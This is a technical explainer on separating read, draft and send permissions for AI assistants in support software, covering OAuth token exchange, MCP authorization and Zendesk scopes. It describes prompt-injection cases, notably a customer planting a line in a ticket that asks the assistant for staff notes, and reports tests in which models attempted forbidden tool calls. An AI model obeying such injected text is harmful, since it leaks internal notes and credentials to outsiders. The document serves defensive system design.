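# Least-privilege access for AI assistants in support tools: separate permissions to read, draft and send

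## Support tools, assistants and the powers to read, draft and send

Least-privilege access means giving an AI assistant only the permissions it needs for its current work. This now matters in practice in customer support because an assistant can do much of what an employee does in the support software, including looking up a customer, reading the correspondence, writing an answer and posting it. Although the employee sees one chat window, the organisation can still grant permission to read, draft and send separately.

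A support tool is the software in which an organisation receives, discusses and answers customers' requests. Each request, with its messages, fields and attachments, is a ticket. The assistant is a language model connected to the support tool. It follows instructions that an employee, here called the staff member, types into the chat, and it acts with the staff member's authority. The word "tool" on its own means one named operation that the assistant can call with defined arguments, such as fetching a ticket or creating a draft.

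### What a ticket contains

A support ticket contains material meant for different readers. The customer and staff can both read the messages between them, but only staff can read internal notes. Some organisations also keep administrative notes, on matters such as suspected fraud or a legal dispute, that only administrators or a small group can open. The ticket links to an account record with the customer's address, plan and invoices. Tickets and account records can also contain credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system), either because the account record has a field for them or because customers paste them into messages.

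Suppose Maya, who works on a software company's billing team, asks the assistant to answer ticket 4182, from a customer who paid twice for September. The ticket has two internal notes. In one, a colleague traces the double charge to a faulty payment retry. In the other, the team lead allows a month's credit if the customer threatens to leave. An administrative note records that the company's lawyers suspect the customer of reselling licences. The account record contains an API key, which the customer's own programs use to log in to the company's service.

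### How the assistant reads and acts

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The host software gives the model a list of tool definitions, the model outputs a structured call, and the host executes the call and returns the result, which may affect the model's next step. For ticket 4182, the calls might fetch the ticket, then list the customer's invoices, then create a draft. Many assistants find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tools that other software offers.

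Each tool call adds its result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. After two calls, the context of Maya's assistant contains the company's standing instructions, Maya's request, the customer's messages, the notes and the invoices. The context lasts for the whole session, so a note the assistant read for one ticket can appear in its reply to another.

Developers can label the parts of this text, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat those parts differently. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not process instructions and data separately. It only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far. A sentence in a customer's message can therefore affect the model much as a sentence from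 Maya does.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Their main reason was to limit the damage from errors, since a program that makes an error can do only what its permissions allow. The principle also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

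An assistant's job changes with every request, so the permissions it needs can change too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The assistant needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the assistant needs different permissions, and untrusted text from the first task may already be in its context. Clearing the context is secure, but the assistant then loses what it had learned.

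To handle Maya's request, the assistant needs to read the ticket and the customer's invoices and save one draft. It doesn't need to delete tickets or search the whole customer base, so a support desk can remove those tools in advance, without predicting what Maya will type.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had a licence to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not specify which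 one it was using for a given file.

In a support tool, an assistant can show users notes they aren't allowed to see even if they don't try to trick it. Suppose the assistant connects through a service account, a non-human account with its own rights, which all staff share and which can open every note. Maya asks for everything known about ticket 4182, and the assistant shows her the administrative note. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes this failure as a mismatch between two permissions, where the agent may access the resource but the user may not. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can query the personnel database.

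### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. The name dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) shared Riley Goodside's examples of a sentence submitted for translation making the model abandon the translation. An attacker can try this on a support desk using only the contact form. The customer on ticket 4182 could add a line asking the assistant for the staff's comments on the case. If the assistant complies and has permission to send, the customer receives the team lead's note about the credit.

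This is another confused deputy problem, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out, but here the attacker reaches the assistant through text it has to read for its work, and the authority it borrows is Maya's. Limiting the assistant to her permissions fixes the service-account problem but not this one, because Maya is allowed both to read the internal notes and to write to the customer.

Better models resist injected instructions more often, though it is hard to say how much more. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models against injected text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which a company might choose for high volumes, attempted the forbidden call in 60% of trials on average. Fifteen flagship models did so in 19%, and one of them never did. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and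 the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. Christodorescu and colleagues note that even if a model denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

David C doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He recommends limits outside the model and cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for a support assistant, which could no longer open the internal notes after reading a customer's message because the customer isn't allowed to see them. A support desk can follow a looser version and withhold the tools that would do the most harm in a customer's hands, with sending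 near the top of the list.

### Logging in is not permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. A valid token identifies an assistant as Maya's, but the support tool must still check whether that assistant may open the administrative note.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely known kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy before executing it. The usual format check would reject a malformed email address in a send call but accept a well-formed address that belongs to the wrong person. Developers can add a policy check themselves. The audit did not cover what Stripe's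 remote service may do internally.

### Reading, drafting and sending

A tool's effects are a better guide than its name to whether it can read, draft or send, because a tool called "update ticket" may do all three. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes this approach for people without a software background, organizing permissions by everyday consequences such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information.

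Reading a record leaves it unchanged but discloses it to the assistant, because the text enters the assistant's context. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text has also left the organisation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats that transfer as a disclosure that needs its own permission. Revoking access later prevents further reads but does not remove the text from the session.

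A draft is an internal change that staff can undo. It stays in the ticket, where Maya can correct or delete it. If she notices what is wrong with a bad draft, she loses only some time.

Nobody can recall a reply once the customer has it; a correction can only follow it. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that access to a document need not include authority to send it. If a single tool both writes and posts a reply, Maya has no chance to step in. If the assistant can only draft, the reply does not go out until she clicks send. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a confirmation that names the recipients and the attachment over one that merely asks whether to continue.

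An administrator can widen an assistant's powers without changing its permissions, by changing a setting elsewhere in the support tool, such as a notification rule. An internal note can ordinarily be undone, but if the tool emails each new note to everyone who follows the ticket, and one follower is an outside contractor, an assistant that adds a note has in effect sent a message. Similarly, if a company rule posts any draft after ten minutes unless someone objects, permission to draft becomes permission to send with a delay.

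### Effective permission

A grant is a decision that gives the assistant permission for stated operations on stated records. A ceiling is a limit, set by the organisation, that no grant or request may exceed. Access is delegated when the assistant acts for an identified staff member and within that person's rights. What the assistant may then do is the overlap of three sets:

$$E = R \cap G \cap C$$

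R is the set of operations the staff member may perform on records, G is the set in the assistant's grant, and C is the set the organisation's ceilings allow. The effective permission, E, contains only the operations that are in all three sets.

Commercial systems already work this way in part. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses the term "effective permission" for the overlap between what a user may do and what an application may do on the user's behalf. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who opens a file through an app. The request succeeds only if the file is in her own drive and the app holds the scope for reading her files. A scope is a label in an access token that names a class of operations. OAuth token exchange addresses how a token comes to carry Alice's authority.

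In Amazon's cloud service, a user in a company account can ordinarily perform an action only if the user's own policies and the company-wide policies all allow it, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides permission granted by the others. According to the same page, policies attached to a user and policies attached to a resource combine by union within one account, so adding a policy of either type can expand access.

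In this example, the grant for Maya's request covers reading ticket 4182 and its account record, and saving a draft on that ticket. The company's ceiling bars every assistant from credentials. The table shows who may see what.

| Material | Customer | Maya | Administrators | Assistant acting for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on ticket 4182 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two internal notes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
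| Administrative note | No | No | Yes | No: outside Maya's rights |
| Plan and invoices in the account record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API key in the account record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the ceiling on credentials |
| The billing team's other tickets | No | Yes | Yes | No: outside the grant |

Maya may send replies, but her assistant may not, because its grant covers drafting but not sending. The grant has to set this limit beforehand because the wording of her request cannot settle it. "Answer ticket 4182" might mean "write me something" or "deal with it", and Surapani and colleagues observe that requests of this sort state a goal without stating the permitted operations or recipients.

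The formula applies to one operation at a time, so it cannot express rules such as "no more than twenty records an hour" or "no sending after reading an internal note", which require a record of what the assistant has already done. It also doesn't keep internal notes out of the draft. The assistant is allowed to read them, and if the team lead's remark about the credit ends up in the text, Maya has to catch it before she presses send.

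## OAuth token exchange: how a staff member's authority passes to an assistant

When Maya's assistant requests ticket 4182, the support tool receives the request from a program, often on another computer. The tool must identify whose rights apply and what the grant allows before it can determine the effective permission. Many online services get this information through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests.

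### From sign-in to the support tool's own check

OAuth divides the work among several programs. The client, here the host software that runs the assistant, requests access. The authorization server issues tokens after the user has signed in. The resource server holds the data. In the Model Context Protocol, the MCP server is the resource server, whether it is part of the support tool or stands in front of it.

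Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which for Maya would run as follows:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its refusal tells the client where to find the authorization server and, ideally, which scopes to request.
2. The client opens Maya's browser at the authorization server, where she signs in.
3. Maya sees what the assistant is asking for and approves it.
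4. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the client trades the code for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it made before the sign-in, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The client sends the token with every request. The model writes the tool call, but the host can attach the token, which therefore never has to enter the model's context.
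6. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, unexpired, meant for this server and sufficient for the operation. The support tool then checks whether Maya herself may open ticket 4182.

Developers can easily leave out the last check, because by then the token has passed every other one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient, without authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake. If the support tool relies on scopes alone, an assistant with a scope for reading tickets can read every ticket in the system, whatever Maya's own rights are.

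In terms of the earlier formula, the token's scopes carry part of the grant, G, and the name in the token lets the tool look up Maya's rights, R. The organisation can apply its ceilings, C, at the authorization server, which can decline to issue a scope, and at the support tool, which can reject a call.

### Exchanging one token for another

A request often passes through more than one service. The MCP server may need to call a separate ticket service, but the token it received is good only for the MCP server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to obtain a second token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the specification as RFC 8693.

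The MCP server sends the authorization server the token it holds for Maya, called the subject token. It can also include an actor token that identifies the assistant, and specify the service it will call and the scopes it needs. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which can grant less access than the old one. In the specification's main example, the new token lasts one minute.

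Maya's original token may contain a "may_act" entry naming the program that is allowed to act for her, which the authorization server can use to refuse any other program. The specification doesn't require the requesting program to prove its own identity, but it warns that without such proof, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Decoded, the new token for Maya's request might look like this. The field names are standard, and the values are invented.

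```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "scope": "tickets:read drafts:write",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

Each field is a claim. The issuer, "iss", is the authorization server. The subject, "sub", is the person whose rights apply, and "act" identifies the assistant using them. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token. The scopes allow reading tickets and saving drafts, but not sending. The expiry, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026. Authorization servers typically sign such tokens, so adding a scope invalidates the signature.

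To fetch the customer's invoices, the MCP server would request another token with the billing system as its audience. A single token for both services would be riskier. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services counts as a request for every scope at every service. Suppose the assistant needs to write in the ticket system but only read in the billing system, and both systems use the plain scope names "read" and "write". With one combined token, the assistant could also write in the billing system.

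Downstream services can repeat the exchange, and each new token can nest the earlier actors inside its "act" claim. The nested names serve only as a history. The specification requires a service deciding on access to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor.

### Impersonation, delegation and service accounts

RFC 8693 describes two ways to use Maya's authority. In impersonation, the token names only Maya, so the service receiving it cannot distinguish the assistant from her. In delegation, the token names both her and the assistant, as in the example. Many integrations use neither and connect through a service account with its own permissions.

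| | Impersonation | Delegation | Service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can reach | Maya's records, within the token's scopes | The same, less anything the tool bars assistants from | Whatever the account can open, whoever is asking |
| What the log shows | Maya | Maya and the assistant | The account, and Maya only if the integration records her separately |
| When Maya changes team | Access follows her new rights | Access follows her new rights | Nothing changes |
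| When Maya leaves | Access ends with her account, once existing tokens stop working | The same | The account keeps working |

Impersonation is the easiest to introduce because any support tool that recognises its own users can handle it. The assistant can't do anything Maya couldn't, as long as the tool checks her rights. However, if a customer receives another customer's invoice, the log attributes the message to Maya whether she or the assistant wrote it. The token can carry a "client_id" claim naming the program that requested it, which helps if the tool logs that claim.

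South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that delegation should replace impersonation because nobody is clearly accountable when an agent looks like its user. Delegation also makes some limits on assistants enforceable. If Maya may read an API key but assistants may not, a support tool that receives only the name "Maya" can't tell when to block the request. But delegation requires both the authorization server and the support tool to handle the assistant's name as well as Maya's.

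A service account suits work that no staff member is directing, such as sorting new tickets overnight. The account can have its own narrow rights, for example to read new tickets and set their category. The company could instead run the job on a staff member's authority, because an authorization server can issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens while the user is away. However, the log would then attribute the assistant's work to that person, and the job would stop when they left the company.

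The sorting account should be used only for sorting. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose, and warns against reusing a service account or sharing a secret among agents. If the whole billing team also uses the sorting account to chat with an assistant, it soon needs the combined rights of everyone on the team. For a chat assistant like Maya's, delegation is the better choice where the support tool allows it.

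An assistant in a team's shared chat channel fits none of the three well. Maya and her team lead have different rights, but both may ask it questions there and both can read every answer. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people at once. Until one exists, a cautious support desk could limit such an assistant to information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

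### Token lifetime and revocation

If the support tool looks up Maya's current rights at every call, a change to them applies to the assistant immediately. If the tool instead relies on a list of roles copied into the token, the assistant keeps her old rights until the token expires.

Suppose the MCP server exchanges Maya's token at 9:55 for one valid for an hour, and she leaves the company at 10:00. The company disables her account immediately, which stops new tokens, but the exchanged one may work until 10:55. Under RFC 8693, the exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens, and whether cancelling the first also cancels the second depends on the implementation. Checking at every call whether her access is still valid would close the gap, and a five-minute token would limit it to five minutes.

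Short lifetimes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen integration token, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. Long tasks can outlast these tokens, so clients also hold refresh tokens, which are also worth stealing. For public clients, such as desktop programs that cannot store a secret securely, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

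Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed operation can outlast the approval it was prepared under. If Maya schedules a reply for Monday and loses access to the account on Friday, the support tool should check her authority again before sending it. Microsoft advises organisations to test revocation as they would any other feature, by disabling an agent's identity and confirming that its tokens stop working.

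### What the MCP specification requires

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, as turning fixes for confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. But these requirements apply only to servers that use the protocol's authorization, which is optional and covers only servers reached over the web. A server that runs as a local program on Maya's computer takes its credentials from the computer's settings, which may include a key that the whole team shares.

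Where the rules apply, the client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. The server also must not pass the client's token to the systems behind it, a practice called token passthrough. It needs a separate token for each system.

Passthrough saves an exchange, but according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, it can bypass limits on the rate or content of requests and cause the next system to log the wrong source for a request. The specification does not define how the server should obtain the second token, and South reported in 2025 that developers often built their own solutions for this step. Token exchange fits here because RFC 8693 describes a server trading the token it received for one it can use elsewhere.

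The assistant may also need more scopes partway through a session. Suppose it holds the scopes for reading tickets and saving drafts, then tries to post a reply. The server should return an "insufficient scope" error that names the missing scope. The client then asks the authorization server for a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. According to Model Context Protocol, the client would lose permissions it needs for other operations if it left out the earlier scopes.

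This makes permissions easy to add but hard to remove. If Maya approves sending for one reply, the assistant can read, draft and send for as long as the new token lasts, and the client will request the same set again next time. Access can also widen when a server names no scopes in its first refusal, because the client then requests every scope the server advertises. The security guidance also recommends that a server asking for more scopes include related ones that "commonly work together", to spare users repeated prompts. Drafting and sending fit that description, so a support tool that follows this advice without care will combine the two permissions the desk wanted to separate.

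The authorization server doesn't have to grant everything a client requests. A support desk can configure it never to issue the sending scope to the chat assistant, even if Maya approves it. This is safer than relying on her to refuse, because people who see many consent screens tend to approve them without reading them.

A newer extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, removes the consent screen for each server. An administrator uses the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, to set which MCP servers each group or role may use. Employees then sign in once. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Model Context Protocol's launch announcement named Okta as the first supported identity provider and listed Atlassian, Asana and Linear among the services that had adopted the extension.

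With this extension, the company can withdraw an assistant's connections by changing Maya's group when she moves to another team. But Maya may never see a list of what her assistant can do, in which case nobody else checks whether an administrator has granted too much access. The support tool still has to decide which tickets Maya may open.

### The IETF drafts

Enterprise-Managed Authorization relies on *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a specification that the IETF's OAuth working group was still drafting in mid-2026. The specification builds on token exchange and describes how an application can use proof of a person's login to obtain a token for another company's service. Both companies must already trust the same identity provider. Products have adopted the mechanism, but the latest draft cited here is version 04, of 21 May 2026, and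 its details may still change.

Work on naming the assistant in the token was at an earlier stage. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards provide the "act" claim but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, and no common way for servers to signal that they support it. He submitted this first version as an individual on 30 April 2026, and it expires on 1 November unless he renews it.

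When a request passes through several agents, RFC 8693 lets a token list the earlier actors but sets no shared rules for preserving or verifying that list. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, draft of June 2026) proposes six alternative sets of rules. A company buying a support assistant in 2026 therefore can't assume that two products that support token exchange will record the assistant in the same way.

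### What a token cannot settle

The scope "tickets:read" in Maya's token covers every ticket she may open, though her request concerned only ticket 4182. Support tools vary in how finely they divide their scopes, as Zendesk's list will show, but Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes that MCP standardises as coarse-grained. To limit the assistant to one ticket, the support tool or a program in front of it must check the ticket number in each call against the grant.

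The "act" claim helps only if the receiving service reads it. A support tool that reads "sub" and ignores "act" will log the assistant's work under Maya's name, so delegation becomes impersonation in practice. An administrator can test this in a few minutes by having the assistant save a draft and checking the log entry. According to Microsoft, such an entry should include the agent's identity, the user it acted for, the scope, the record and the action.

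Even a complete entry doesn't show why the assistant acted. If a customer's message contains an injected instruction, the resulting call carries the same valid token as a call that Maya wanted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where the text behind an action came from, and argue that a service should check both before it allows the action. An OAuth token of the kind shown here provides only the first.

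Finally, delegation copies any mistakes in the employee's own permissions. Suppose Maya spent last winter on the fraud team, and nobody removed her access to administrative notes when she left. She can still read the note about licence reselling, so the assistant passes every check described here and can read it too. Maya might never have opened that note, but the assistant could retrieve it and use it in a draft.

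Microsoft recommends regular reviews to remove stale permissions. A company that can't complete one before it introduces the assistant can bar every assistant from administrative notes, even when the staff member may read them. The support tool can enforce that rule only if it can distinguish the assistant from Maya.

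## Zendesk: limiting what the assistant can read

Zendesk applies two checks when an assistant requests a ticket. The assistant's token must have a suitable scope, and the person the assistant acts for must have a role that allows access. Scopes cover whole classes of data and roles mostly cover whole tickets, so a company that wants to hide one ticket field from the assistant must add its own check.

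### Scopes and the "allowed scopes" setting

On 6 August 2026, Zendesk (2026) announced a longer list of OAuth scopes and a new setting called "allowed scopes", with a rollout over 10 and 11 August. Two of the list's 52 scopes, "read" and "write", cover all the account's data. The others each cover one kind of data, such as tickets, users or help-centre articles, and most kinds of data have separate scopes for reading and writing.

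The new setting limits which scopes a client may request. An administrator selects the allowed scopes in the client's entry in Zendesk's Admin Center. If the client requests any other scope, Zendesk rejects the request with a 400 error labelled "invalid_scope". Suppose Maya's company allows only "tickets:read" and "users:read", and a developer later configures the assistant to request "tickets:write" too. The request fails, so Maya can't approve the extra scope by mistake.

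Allowed scopes limit only the clients that an administrator has configured with them. A client without them can keep requesting the same scopes as before. If a company connected an assistant in 2025 with "read" and "write", the August change did not affect it until someone edited that client. The limit applies when a client requests a token, so older tokens may still carry the broader scopes, and the administrator should also revoke them.

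Some products can't use the longer list yet. Redpanda's *Zendesk Managed MCP Server*, the manual for a hosted server that connects assistants to Zendesk, tells administrators to register the general "read" and "write" scopes. They can leave out "write" if the assistant only needs to read, but "read" still lets it see everything in the account that the user's role allows.

### What the ticket scopes combine

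According to Zendesk's descriptions, the "tickets:read" scope covers a ticket's contents, comments, conversation history, tags, fields and audits (records of each change to the ticket). "tickets:write" covers adding comments and tags, but also merging tickets, marking them as spam and permanently deleting them. A support desk might want to separate several of these operations, but it can't do so with scopes alone.

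| What the desk wants to allow | What the same scope also allows |
|---|---|
| Reading the customer's messages | Reading internal notes and the ticket's change history |
| Reading ticket 4182 | Reading every other ticket that Maya's role lets her open |
| Adding an internal note | Posting a reply to the customer |
| Correcting a tag | Deleting the ticket permanently |

Notes and replies share a scope because Zendesk stores both as comments. *Ticket comments*, Zendesk's developer reference, describes a "public" property on each comment that is true for replies the customer can see and false for internal notes. A program creates either one by updating the ticket. Leaving the property out is risky because later comments take the value set when the ticket was created. If the ticket began with a public message from the customer, a comment without the property is also public.

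The comment object has no draft state, so the simplest way to keep drafting separate from sending is to give the assistant only "tickets:read", let it write the draft in the chat window, and have Maya copy the text into Zendesk. Fullstory's *Zero-Context-Switch Support*, an account by a member of a software company's support team, describes a similar routine, in which the draft appears in the chat and a person decides what to send. If Maya's company wants the draft in the ticket, a small program between the assistant and Zendesk can save it as an internal note, with "public" always set to false. The program holds the token with "tickets:write", and the model can't change the setting.

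Off-the-shelf servers don't always separate public comments from internal ones. In Redpanda's server, a single tool changes a ticket's status and tags and can add either kind of comment. An administrator who turns off that tool to prevent public comments also stops the assistant from adding internal ones.

Read access is no easier to divide. The call that lists a ticket's comments returns public comments and internal notes together, with no option to request only the public ones. Denis14 (2023) asked for such an option in *Ticket comments API*, a post on Zendesk's user forum, and a Zendesk employee suggested filtering the results in the developer's own code. The developer reference still doesn't list an option to request only public comments.

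A filter on that call alone would also miss other copies of the notes, so a company has to check the other routes too. Audit records repeat the text of each comment along with its "public" value, as the sample response in Zendesk's *Ticket audits* shows. The scope "ticket_views:read" covers both saved lists of tickets and the tickets those lists return.

### The customer's view of a ticket

Zendesk's Requests API leaves out internal notes. Zendesk's *Ticket requests* describes it as the view of a ticket for an "end user", Zendesk's term for a customer. The API returns only public comments and certain fields, and it has its own scopes, "requests:read" and "requests:write". This suits an assistant that talks to customers. If the assistant's token belongs to the customer and carries only "requests:read", an injected instruction can't make Zendesk return an internal note.

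The Requests API doesn't suit Maya's assistant. Zendesk treats staff who call it as end users, so Maya would presumably see only requests she had submitted herself, not the billing team's queue. Her company could give the assistant a token belonging to the customer on ticket 4182, but the assistant would then be acting for the customer instead of Maya. With "requests:write", it could post comments as the customer or mark the problem as solved, since Zendesk's *Tickets vs Requests APIs* lists both among the updates that end users can make.

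### What the staff member's role adds

The second check is whether the employee may open the ticket. Zendesk administrators can let an employee open all tickets, only those of the employee's groups, only those from one organisation, or only those assigned to the employee. If Maya's role limits her to the billing group and the assistant uses her delegated token, a request for a sales ticket fails even though "tickets:read" would allow it.

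That protection disappears if the connection uses somebody else's role. Redpanda warns that a Zendesk API token, a long-lived key that an administrator creates, isn't tied to the person who created it. The email address in the server's settings determines whose role applies. If an administrator enters their own address during setup and never changes it, every employee's assistant reads tickets with that administrator's role.

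Zendesk also has restricted staff accounts, such as the light agent ("agent" is Zendesk's term for human support staff), which can read tickets and write internal notes but can't reply to customers. This role separates notes from replies, which the scopes don't do. In a comment thread on a Zendesk help page, a developer reported that comments came out private whenever the call named a particular author, and was told that a light agent's comments are always private. Zendesk had made the comments private without returning an error. When the developer removed the author's name, the comment went out publicly under the name of the administrator whose token the program was using. The restriction is therefore dependable only if the token belongs to the light agent.

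A company could create a light-agent account for an automatic job that annotates tickets. That account would be a poor replacement for Maya's own account in a chat assistant, because the assistant would have the light agent's access to tickets instead of hers. A contributor account is even more limited. According to Microsoft's *Zendesk Help Center connector*, the contributor role lacks the read permission the connector needs.

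Private ticket groups restrict access further. Most staff outside the group can't open its tickets, so these groups suit subjects such as personnel or fraud. Zendesk also restricts staff who ask for help themselves. If Maya reports a payroll error and the ticket goes to a private personnel group, she loses access to its internal notes and staff-only fields. She can't find the ticket in staff views or searches and has to follow it by email or in the help centre, as a customer would. A stricter setting applies these limits to every ticket a staff member requests, whichever group handles it. Zendesk describes the rule as it works in the Agent Workspace, the screen where staff work, so a company should test whether it also blocks an assistant that uses Maya's token.

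Private groups can also restrict who reads administrative notes. The "public" property has only two values, so an ordinary Zendesk comment can't be visible to administrators and hidden from Maya. If the company's lawyers write their suspicion about licence reselling as an internal note on ticket 4182, Maya and her assistant can both read it. The lawyers should put the note in a separate ticket that belongs to a private legal group, or keep it outside Zendesk.

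### Maya's request through three filters

Suppose the lawyers have done that, and the customer's API key is in a custom field on the customer's Zendesk profile. Maya asks the assistant to answer ticket 4182. The company has put a small MCP server between the assistant and Zendesk. The server has one reading tool for the model, which takes a ticket number.

1. The server checks the number against the grant, which covers only ticket 4182.
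2. It requests the ticket and the customer's profile with Maya's token. Zendesk checks the token's scopes, "tickets:read" and "users:read", and then Maya's role.
3. Zendesk returns the complete records to the server. The server copies the approved fields into a new object and discards the rest.
4. Only the new object enters the model's context.

The result might look like this:

```json
{
  "ticket": 4182,
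  "subject": "Charged twice for September",
  "messages": [
    { "from": "customer", "text": "I paid twice. Please refund one payment." }
  ],
  "internal_notes": [
    { "from": "colleague", "text": "A faulty payment retry caused this." },
    { "from": "team lead", "text": "One month's credit if they threaten to leave." }
  ]
}
```

| Material | Scope | Maya's role | Field filter | Reaches the model? |
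|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages | Allows | Allows | Keeps | Yes |
| Two internal notes | Allows | Allows | Keeps | Yes |
| Lawyers' note in the private group | Allows | Blocks | Never receives it | No |
| API key in the customer's profile | Allows | Allows | Removes | No |
| Customer's IP address and location | Allows | Allows | Removes | No |

The last row comes from Zendesk's sample response, in which a comment includes the writer's IP address, town and map coordinates, none of which are needed to refund a payment. The server should use a list of fields to keep, because a list of fields to remove goes out of date as soon as an administrator adds a new field.

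Trimming responses is already common, though often for another reason. Redpanda's server, for example, drops web links and rarely used fields to reduce the text the model has to process. But its tools for looking up users return full user records, which is where the API key would be in this example. The server can also offer tools that query tickets and comments like database tables, which provide a second route to the same data. In organisations where this feature is available, the creation form turns it on by default. Administrators may be able to hide columns from those queries, but this doesn't change what the ordinary ticket tools return.

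Redpanda's tool for listing tickets accepts a group as a filter, but the manual warns that the results may include tickets from other groups, because Zendesk doesn't document that filter for the underlying call. A server that enforces a grant should therefore also check every returned ticket against the grant before passing it on.

A field filter won't remove an API key that the customer pastes into a message, because messages are an approved field. The server can search messages for strings that look like keys, but it will miss some. Zendesk can permanently remove a string from a comment, and the company should also cancel the exposed key. The filter also can't use the "public" property to distinguish the colleague's useful explanation from the team lead's remark about credit, since both are internal notes. The company could withhold both and let Maya paste the explanation into the chat.

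Drafts also need to be checked for placeholders. A placeholder is a field name in double curly brackets, which Zendesk replaces with the field's value when it processes a comment. A draft could therefore contain a placeholder for a field the assistant has never read, and if Zendesk supports that placeholder, the customer might receive the value. The server can remove placeholders from drafts or permit only harmless ones, such as the ticket number.

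### Why an instruction is not enough

Giving the assistant the whole record and telling it not to mention the API key is less safe than filtering the key out. The key is still in the context, so an injected instruction in the customer's message could lead the assistant to reveal it. Such a rule takes a minute to set up and will often work, but in Mellafe Zuvic's tests even flagship models sometimes followed injected instructions against a rule. Those tests measured forbidden actions, not the disclosure of secrets.

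A model can also reveal a secret by refusing to discuss it. Suppose the lawyers' note were in the context with an instruction to keep it confidential. If Maya asked whether the customer should get a discount and the assistant replied that it couldn't discuss the legal position, she would learn that there was one. The note might also affect the tone of a draft without appearing in it.

The filter is easier to test than an instruction to the model. An administrator can put a made-up key in a test customer's profile, call the tool and search the result for it. If the key isn't there, the model can't repeat it, however someone words the request. A similar test of an instruction shows only that the model followed it that time.

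If the assistant can't read the lawyers' note, it might draft a friendly offer to a customer the company is about to sue. Maya could make the same mistake without an assistant, since she can't see the note either. An administrator could mark the ticket as needing approval before any offer, without giving the reason.

### Search indexes, summaries and attachments

An assistant often searches an index, which is a copy of the tickets, because that is faster than requesting each one from Zendesk. Microsoft's *Zendesk ticket overview* describes a connector that copies tickets into the search system behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. The connector checks for changes every 15 minutes and goes through everything once a day. It also copies Zendesk's users, groups and organisations so that search results can follow Zendesk's permissions.

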